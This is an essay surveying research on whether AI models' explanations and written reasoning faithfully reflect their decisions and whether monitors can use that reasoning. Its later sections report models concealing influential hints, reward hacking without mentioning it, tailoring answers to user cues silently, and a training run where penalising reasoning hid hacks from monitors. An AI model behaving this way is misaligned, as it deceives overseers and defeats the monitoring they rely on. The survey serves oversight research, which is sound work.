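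Nisbett and Wilson think people usually explain a choice by using common sense to judge what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by looking back at how they made it. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague gave women a file on a job applicant and varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant's likeability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, and reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other people guessed these influences without reading the file.

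The women's reports and the outsiders' guesses were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For intelligence, both were also nearly right, as the reports correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects and the guesses at 0.98. The women were much less accurate about the other three ratings, as the researchers had predicted, because common sense is a poorer guide to them. This is awkward for overseers, because it suggests that people's reasons are most reliable when an outsider could have guessed them anyway.

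These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. People might also do better if they paid attention to their thinking while deciding. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found signs that the women did have some access to them. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softer may have described her experience correctly but missed its cause, and an overseer needs to know the cause of a fault to correct it.

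### Swapped choices

The stocking study shows that most of the shoppers' reasons must have been wrong, but it doesn't show which shoppers gave the wrong ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave wrong reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

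Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent, and at most 26 percent when the researchers included everything mentioned later. When they missed a swap, they mostly explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others, so a listener would have had little chance of telling them apart.

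Johansson and Hall's group calls this choice blindness, and other researchers have reproduced it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants in Singapore noticed 16.9 percent of swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the effect when people chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task AI developers pay people to do so that a model can learn from their preferences. Fifty participants failed to report 91 percent of 200 swaps. One had picked a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, but when shown a reply that called Lucifer a planet, praised its "specific and accurate information".

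However, people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments with a total of 64 people. Researchers measured participants' pupils and later asked them to identify the swaps. In the experiment with colour photographs, participants reported 56.4 percent of swaps at the time but correctly identified 84.5 percent afterwards, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study, participants identified only 43.5 percent afterwards, so people probably do sometimes miss swapped faces.

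Earlier studies also found that people reported more swaps later than they did immediately. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 adolescents reported about 10 percent of swaps at the time and more than half afterwards. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants who had to identify people noticed 18.9 percent of swaps at once and 60.9 percent at some point.

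This criticism suggests that people are less ignorant of their own choices than they seemed, but not that their reasons are more trustworthy. Ten participants in the colour-photograph experiment never objected to a swap. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the swapped picture anyway. They gave reasons because someone had asked for them, even though they knew they had chosen a different picture.

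### Reasons as commitments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. If they are right, unreliable self-reports would matter less, because reporting causes is not the main purpose of giving reasons. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience may be wrong about what swayed her, but she has told her colleagues what she considers a good reason. If she hires someone with less experience next week, they can ask her to explain herself.

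The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues in *The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology* (2007) that people who describe themselves as having certain beliefs and desires also take on standards to live up to. In her view, they become easier to predict partly because they try to meet those standards and partly because others correct them when they fall short.

If this is right, overseers should judge a reason by what the speaker does next. The swap experiments offer a little evidence that people adjust their behaviour to fit the reasons they give. In the Singapore study, participants' preferences shifted towards the faces they believed they had chosen, including faces they had rejected. But the shift lasted only minutes, and the researchers did not find it days or weeks later. People seem to be only weakly bound by a reason they give once to a stranger. The manager probably keeps to hers because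 her colleagues will remember it and she has a reputation to lose.

Language models tend somewhat to stick to what they have said, but much of this tendency seems to depend on the text in the conversation. Wu had 15 models choose between two replies and explain the choice, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 percent. Wu then repeated the test with models that had stated only their choice, without reasons. Six models still corrected the claim almost every time, but four did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, accepted the claim 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent.

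So some models stuck to the choice because of the written reasons. But when Wu described the choice correctly and pressed the models to change it, the median model did so 91.4 percent of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to keep it, even when it should have changed it. The tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. It then switched answers about a third of the time, whether or not it could see the earlier one.

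These experiments test whether a model keeps to a choice within one conversation. The manager's colleagues expect much more of her, because they expect her reason to apply to the next applicant too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) proposes a more relevant test, which compares a model's stated general principles with its choices in concrete cases. But even a model that did well on this test would usually have no memory of what it had told earlier users, and it would have no job or reputation to lose.

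A model's reason could still work as a commitment if someone else took responsibility for it. A bank could promise that its lending system will honour the reasons in its refusal letters, and test the system by resubmitting applications with the stated problem fixed. If a letter cited a small deposit and a larger one made no difference, the bank would have broken its promise. The applicant could hold the bank to account without knowing whether the system believed anything about her deposit.

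### The double-standard charge

Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to refer to beliefs and goals. They object that many people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. Critics often demand to know how an algorithm works inside but accept a judge's stated reasons, even though these may leave out what influenced her.

The experiments on people support the claim about judges, but they also weaken the case for the proposed remedy. If the reasons people give are poor evidence of what caused their decisions, a machine that gives the same kind of reasons may be no better. An overseer could equally conclude that people should face stricter checks, such as comparing a judge's decisions in similar cases.

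There are also good reasons to treat human and machine explanations differently. A person who is only guessing at her reasons may still be accurate, because common sense about people is often right, as it was about the ratings of intelligence. Nobody has shown that it is equally reliable when a language model applies it to its own computation. A thousand loan officers have different prejudices that partly cancel out, while a thousand copies of one model all share the same prejudices. Engineers can also rerun a model with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a judge, so it seems fair to ask for more evidence about models when it is easy to get.

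The charge of a double standard is fair against some opponents of AI. For example, a hospital might reject an accurate triage system because nobody can explain it, but continue to rely on staff hunches that are less accurate and that the staff can't explain either. Its patients would be worse off.

### Judging answers with and without the reasoning

Even if a model's reasons are not accurate reports, they could help people spot its mistakes. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants made an initial decision about each candidate, saw an AI system's recommendation, and then made a final decision, earning money for each correct one. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

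For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both knew the candidate's education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score. In these later rounds, people who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for people who saw the short reasoning and 81.7 percent for those who saw the long reasoning. The reasoning therefore made people defer slightly more to a system that they knew lacked important information.

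The harm to accuracy is less clear. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning, and by 16.2 and 15.0 points in the two groups that saw it. But reasoning had already modestly improved people's accuracy in the earlier rounds, when deferring to the AI was usually wise. This higher starting point may explain part of those groups' smaller improvement.

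In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, to questions from India's entrance exam for elite engineering colleges. Participants could follow the questions but mostly couldn't solve them. One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

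| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

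Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer noticeably reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, by about seven percentage points. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, and the idea deserves a larger test.

People were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the model worked. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after DeepSeek-R1 had already answered, yet in 83 percent of cases people said the argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the same of the written reasoning in 56.5 percent of cases.

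The hiring and exam experiments may have given different results because the AI's errors had different causes. A mistake in an exam solution can show up as a step that doesn't follow, which a careful reader might notice. The hiring system's reasoning could be sound and still lead to the wrong decision because it didn't include personality fit. If this is right, reading a model's reasoning should help most with errors that appear in the text and least with errors caused by something the text leaves out.

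### What readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, provide some evidence for this. They started with sound reasoning about 400 moral situations, each presented as a picture and a short text, and damaged some of it by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0 percent of the contradictions and 66.3 percent of the inventions, but only 39.4 percent of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the sound reasoning.

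Omissions were also the most common flaw in untampered reasoning from six AI models. Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but did not make them trust the model more. People who agreed with the model's verdict also found fewer errors, perhaps because agreement makes readers careless or because people who find an error stop agreeing. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have judged the verdicts better without it.

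Readers can also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning affected what it wrote later. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had two models reason about simple arithmetic problems, then deleted one earlier sentence at a time to see whether the model would still write the same later sentence. They showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, only one of which changed the later sentence when deleted. People picked the right one 29 percent of the time, while guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40 percent of the time.

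One problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the model started to plan its approach instead of stating the distance. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance changed nothing, although most readers would probably trace the model's statement to that sentence.

This result is striking, but the test is strict. The distance also appeared in the original question, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted it from the reasoning. A sentence can contain useful information and still count as irrelevant in this test if the same information appears elsewhere. The readers may have understood the argument quite well and been wrong only about what the model would write without one part of it, but an overseer needs to know that to predict the model's behaviour.

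Making the reasoning tidier may not solve these problems. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. The participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts. But they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, and they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong in the formats they preferred. Readers in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to follow, and several checked it by searching the web or comparing it with what they already knew.

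### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, researchers had already found that people rely too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced readers.

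In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021), people estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a simple formula. Those who could see the whole formula were better at predicting its estimates, at least when it was short. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. So an explanation can help overseers predict a system while making its faults harder to catch.

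Later work suggests that whether explanations help depends largely on how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people find the exit of a maze with an AI system's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people relied less on wrong answers. Explanations that took as much work to check as solving the maze did not help much. Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often fail because they improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. A route drawn on a maze does this, because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall, but a list of the factors that influenced a medical diagnosis usually doesn't.

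Experiments with language models mostly fit this argument. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a document. They worked faster, without losing accuracy, when shown either an explanation or a few relevant passages. But people who saw the explanation relied on the AI more than those with only the full document, and people who saw the passages relied on it less.

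Some studies are more favourable to written explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom to trust, and their accuracy rose by 29 percent when they could read a model's explanations. The group was small, and a higher score does not show that they got better at rejecting wrong explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI system's help and described its explanations as helpful, particularly when its advice was right or highly confident. As the exam experiment showed, such ratings are weak evidence that explanations actually help.

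*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, is the best overall summary of how people and AI work together. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. The result for explanations averages over good and bad ones, however, so it doesn't refute Fok and Weld. An overseer also doesn't always need to outperform the AI on average, because a reviewer who catches one disastrous recommendation may be worth having even if she makes several small mistakes.

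A source passage can show that an answer is wrong without showing why the model gave it. Passages can help people catch individual errors even if the model has no beliefs or its explanation is unfaithful, but they are much less useful for diagnosing the fault behind those errors. This approach also requires something people can check the answer against, and no passage can settle a prediction about whether a prisoner will reoffend, for example.

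### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People can also use a machine's knowledge by learning it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters. All four had won a world title, according to Hewitt and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one.

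To find the concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with weaker lines it had searched. They looked for a pattern in the program's activations that consistently separated the better lines from the worse ones. Each pattern was a candidate concept with no name or description. The researchers collected positions in which it was especially strong.

Most candidate concepts were not worth a grandmaster's time, so the researchers first tested whether each one could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained the weaker version on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also compared the concepts with patterns from human games and from AlphaZero's games, and kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones,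 since grandmasters would probably already know the rest.

The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions on their own. Then they studied the moves and continuations AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody gave them a definition of the concepts or a reason for the moves, so they had to work out from examples what AlphaZero was doing.

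The study is good evidence that people can learn something from a machine's internal concepts without a human-style reason. A grandmaster's answer counted as correct when it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the players had become better at predicting the program in situations they hadn't seen, which is a skill that overseers need.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that practised on the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier later positions. A larger study could settle this by giving half the players AlphaZero's moves and the other half a strong human player's analysis.

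The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, which probably removed many of those that people would find hardest. The grandmasters' success therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not how many are beyond human understanding. The grandmasters were also among the best chess players in the world, studying a game with fixed rules and a program that could supply the preferred move for every position. The people who oversee a hospital's triage system or a bank's lending model will rarely have that much expertise or such a reliable source of correct answers.

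## Experiments on the reasoning that models write

Language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, whereas AlphaZero gave the grandmasters only moves. Many researchers treat this text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning and found that 244 treated it as an explanation, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. Park and colleagues found that readers are bad at noticing what such text leaves out. To learn how much it leaves out, researchers introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

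### The hint experiment

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." (The counts in this example are invented.) On 800 questions the model's answer stays the same, and on the other 200 it switches to the hinted answer. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused most of the switches. The researcher then reads the reasoning that came before the 200 switched answers. In 50 cases the reasoning gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, and in the other 150 it argues for the answer without mentioning the professor. The model's faithfulness score is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent.

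The score leaves out the 800 questions on which the model ignored the hint, because there was no influence to mention. A careful researcher also allows for chance, since models choose their words partly at random and some answers would change without any hint. If repeating the plain questions moves 20 answers to the same wrong options, about 20 of the 200 switches were not caused by the professor's hint, and the score rises to 50 out of 180, or 28 percent.

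A low score shows that the reasoning left out something that changed the answer. Reasoning with a high score may still be incomplete, because a model that mentions the professor may leave out influences that nobody planted.

The design goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned it in their written reasoning, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. This rules out the simplest view of written reasoning, that the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

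Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, often failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the rate at which they mentioned the hints was as low as 25 percent for some types of hint.

Anthropic's researchers also tried to improve the score by training models to make better use of their reasoning, but the improvement was small and soon levelled off. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks that contained a reward hack, an illegitimate way of getting a high score. The models learned to use the hacks but in most cases almost never mentioned them, according to a forum post about *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

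A commenter on the same post warned against drawing broad conclusions from this. A model produces each token in one pass through its layers, which can hold only a limited amount of computation. For longer computations, it has to write down intermediate results that later passes can use. Noticing a hint that gives the answer fits easily into one pass, so the model doesn't need to write about it. Working out how to deceive a trainer without getting caught is much harder, and the commenter expects a model to need written reasoning for that.

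### Newer results

Young gave 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 498 questions with six types of misleading hint. The models chose the hinted wrong answer 10,506 times. Young then searched their reasoning and the answers shown to the user for keywords, such as "professor" when the hint cited an expert and "leaked" when it offered stolen information. The reasoning contained a keyword in 88 percent of these cases, but the answer contained one in only 33 percent. In 12 percent, neither did. The gap was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning contained a keyword 93 percent of the time, while none of its 819 answers did. People who see only the answers would therefore miss most of the signs of a hint that appear in the reasoning.

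Hints in these experiments usually arrive in the user's message. An AI agent also reads emails, files and web pages through software tools, and any of these may indicate what the user would like to hear. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on such cues. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the cue suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model has to infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

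The researchers measured how often the answer took the side the cue suggested and, among those answers, how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers take the suggested side, and the reasoning states that decision in 300 of those 500. The rate of stated decisions is then 0.6, and the model follows the cue without saying so in 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.2, of all runs.

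All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they could read it in a summary. The difference between tool and user ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Asking for better reasons didn't reliably help. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference for seven models, but for one of these, Qwen 3.5, this was mainly because the model also began to follow cues in the user's message without saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 0.07.

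Some of these silent cases may be coincidences. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match the cue half the time. The models matched the cue at rates between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model took no firm side without a cue, which should remove many coincidences but perhaps not all. If models ignore tool outputs more often than they ignore users, the remaining coincidences could explain part of the difference. It would help to know how often a model's answer switches sides when the cue does.

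Even so, Mayne and colleagues found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that explanations from every model they tested made that model's behaviour easier to predict, and that the same was true of written reasoning.

### Why the measurements disagree

Young's 88 percent and Anthropic's 25 percent measure different things. A model might write "the professor says C, but let me work it out for myself" and then produce a bad argument for C. A keyword search would count this as a mention, although the text misstates why the model chose C. For hints that cited a professor, Young's search found a keyword in 97.6 percent of cases, but a language model judging the reasoning from the same experiment rated only 53.9 percent of it as faithful. Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can shift a faithfulness score by up to 30 percentage points.

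Gema and colleagues set a higher standard than either, because the reasoning has to state a decision and not merely refer to the cue. They had one language model judge all the transcripts, then had another judge them again. The second judge found more stated decisions for every model, but the same differences between users and tools and between summaries and raw material. Comparisons within one study are therefore probably more trustworthy than the scores, and an overseer shouldn't conclude much from a developer's score of 80 percent without knowing who or what did the judging.

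Other tests alter a model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. In experiments described in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, among other changes. If the model gives the same answer despite a mistake, it probably wasn't relying on that part of the text. Models relied heavily on their reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

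The title of *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* hints at a problem with this test. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything will keep its answer however badly researchers damage its written reasoning. A more capable model may therefore look less faithful only because the questions are easier for it.

The two kinds of test can also give opposite results on the same text. A model might take a formula from a leaked answer sheet, do the calculation line by line and never mention the sheet. If researchers changed a line, the answer would change, so the reasoning would pass the test of reliance. But it would fail the hint test because it leaves out where the formula came from.

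Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a similar result for simpler explanations that list the parts of the input that mattered. They show that two common measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency keeps only the listed parts and checks how far the model's confidence in its decision falls, with a small fall being good. Comprehensiveness removes the listed parts instead, so a large fall is good.

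An explanation can score well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a lender's model is 90 percent confident in refusing an applicant who has a low income and a short credit history, and either would have been enough for a refusal. The explanation "low income" gets a perfect score for sufficiency, because the model is still 90 percent confident when given only the income. But it scores zero on comprehensiveness, because removing the income changes nothing as long as the credit history is there.

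Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, and that these have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the refusal. They find that the law and the purpose of the notice support some choices but leave others open. An applicant who plans to get a better-paid job and reapply would surely want to know that her income wasn't the only obstacle, so the comprehensiveness score matters more for her.

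Researchers can also test the measures themselves. Shanklin and colleagues mention work by Chan and colleagues that compares measures by how often they score faithful explanations above random ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) proposes a framework for checking the reliability of measures applied to written reasoning. Such checks are most convincing when researchers already know which explanations are faithful. For a large model, they usually have to plant the cause of its answer to know this, as in the hint experiment, and a measure that works on planted causes may not work on others. Even a perfectly reliable measure could be wrong for a particular purpose. Comprehensiveness, for example, would not suit someone who only wants to know whether her low income was enough for a refusal.

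### Incomplete reasoning that still gives a model away

Even incomplete reasoning can let an overseer catch a model using leaked answers, if it contains enough for her or a monitoring program to tell that something is wrong. This property is called monitorability, and METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that it matters more for safety than faithfulness does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats written reasoning as a scratchpad that the model uses for hard tasks rather than as the model's account of itself.

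METR repeated Anthropic's experiment with harder clues. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which are hard to guess, and kept only problems that a model got wrong ten times out of ten. A model that then gave the right answer must have used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, from plain statements of the answer to puzzles. In one puzzle, two colleagues discuss a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and the reader has to solve it and add 4. METR also estimated how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything.

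Models were unreliable even on complex clues by the strict standard, which requires the reasoning to mention the clue. METR also used a relaxed standard, which the reasoning meets if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step from the clue to the answer. METR illustrates the difference with an imagined clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7. It lies about where the numbers came from, but its reasoning shows how it used them. Among 21,272 runs in which a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

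METR then gave o3, an OpenAI model, the problems, the reasoning and the answers, but not the clues, and had it judge whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues so easy that the model never needed to write about them. This is possible because when a model makes no progress on a hard problem and then produces the correct number, a reader can tell that the number came from somewhere else.

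METR's runs weren't very natural. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR used a special prompt to make models rely on them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more. Modest efforts to prompt the models to disguise their reasoning didn't change the results much. The results are also limited to models from 2025 or earlier.

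Even a monitor this accurate could raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one run in 1,000 involved a leaked answer, then in 100,000 runs the monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 would be real. That may be fine for a company that can have another model recheck every alarm, but probably not for one whose staff must check them all.

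*CoT Monitoring* reports that OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o watch a stronger model for reward hacking on coding tasks during a training run. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's written reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

Gema and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They used two language models as monitors to detect answers tailored to the user's preferences. Both monitors did worse in the conditions where the models being monitored more often followed cues without saying so. For the newer monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, reading the reasoning gave a detectable benefit when the cue was in the user's message, but not when it came from a tool.

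The two studies' results probably differ because their monitors had to detect different things. A correct answer to a problem that the model can't solve leaves an obvious gap in the reasoning. An argument for resettling refugees leaves no such gap, because the model could have written the same argument without knowing anything about the user. If so, monitors will do well at catching a model that cheats on a hard task and badly at catching one that flatters its users, regardless of how honest the reasoning is.

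Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They had models look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code, then had a jury of three OpenAI models judge the analyses. The jury could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. It still did worse than a rule that called every analysis correct. On one model's analyses, the jury was 42 percent accurate and the rule was 53 percent accurate. Across analyses from three models, the jury recognised only 4 of the 34 that were incorrect.

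In one case, a model claimed that certain characters in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character. The mistake was there in what the model wrote, so whether reasoning is monitorable depends on who reads it. For the same reason, a bank can't assume that its own staff will spot what a laboratory's monitor spots.

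The same case is less convincing as an example of faithful reasoning. Li and colleagues removed a pattern in one model's activations that they had linked to identifying flaws, and the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11 cases. This is some evidence that the pattern affects the verdict, but little evidence about whether the whole written analysis matches the model's computation.

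In their other case, by contrast, they gave models factual questions with hints from an authority, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't. Seven methods of looking inside the model failed to find a compact cause for the changes, so nobody knows whether the reasoning was faithful. But a rule that used only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success doesn't show how useful the reasoning was. A fair test of monitorability has to include a monitor that can't read the reasoning.

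Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning to state which property the claim is about and what text the monitor saw. They also want each step of the argument labelled as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their proposal seems sensible, because monitorable reasoning is enough for raising an alarm, but diagnosing a fault or justifying a refusal requires faithful reasoning.

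### Google's accidental penalty

Monitorability can also get worse when developers try to make the reasoning look better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety documentation.

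Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

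If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, these figures imply that silent hacks roughly quadrupled rather than tripled. A model that began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, would have ended with 126, 46 of them silent. The hacks it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

This could happen without the model intending to hide anything. Training makes penalised outputs less likely, and a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the hack or by writing about it less. Hacks still earned a high score, so the model would have scored lower if it gave them up, but not if it only wrote about them less.

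The comparison run makes it likely that the penalty caused the change, but one small run doesn't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The model may have described some of the "silent" hacks in other words, though a monitor that looked for the old words would still miss them. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

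Young's results fit the same pattern. The hints were mostly missing from the answers that users see, and developers train models heavily on those answers. Young suggests that models may learn to leave a hint out of the answer, where it would look suspicious, but keep it in the reasoning, where it helps them. He hasn't tested this hypothesis.

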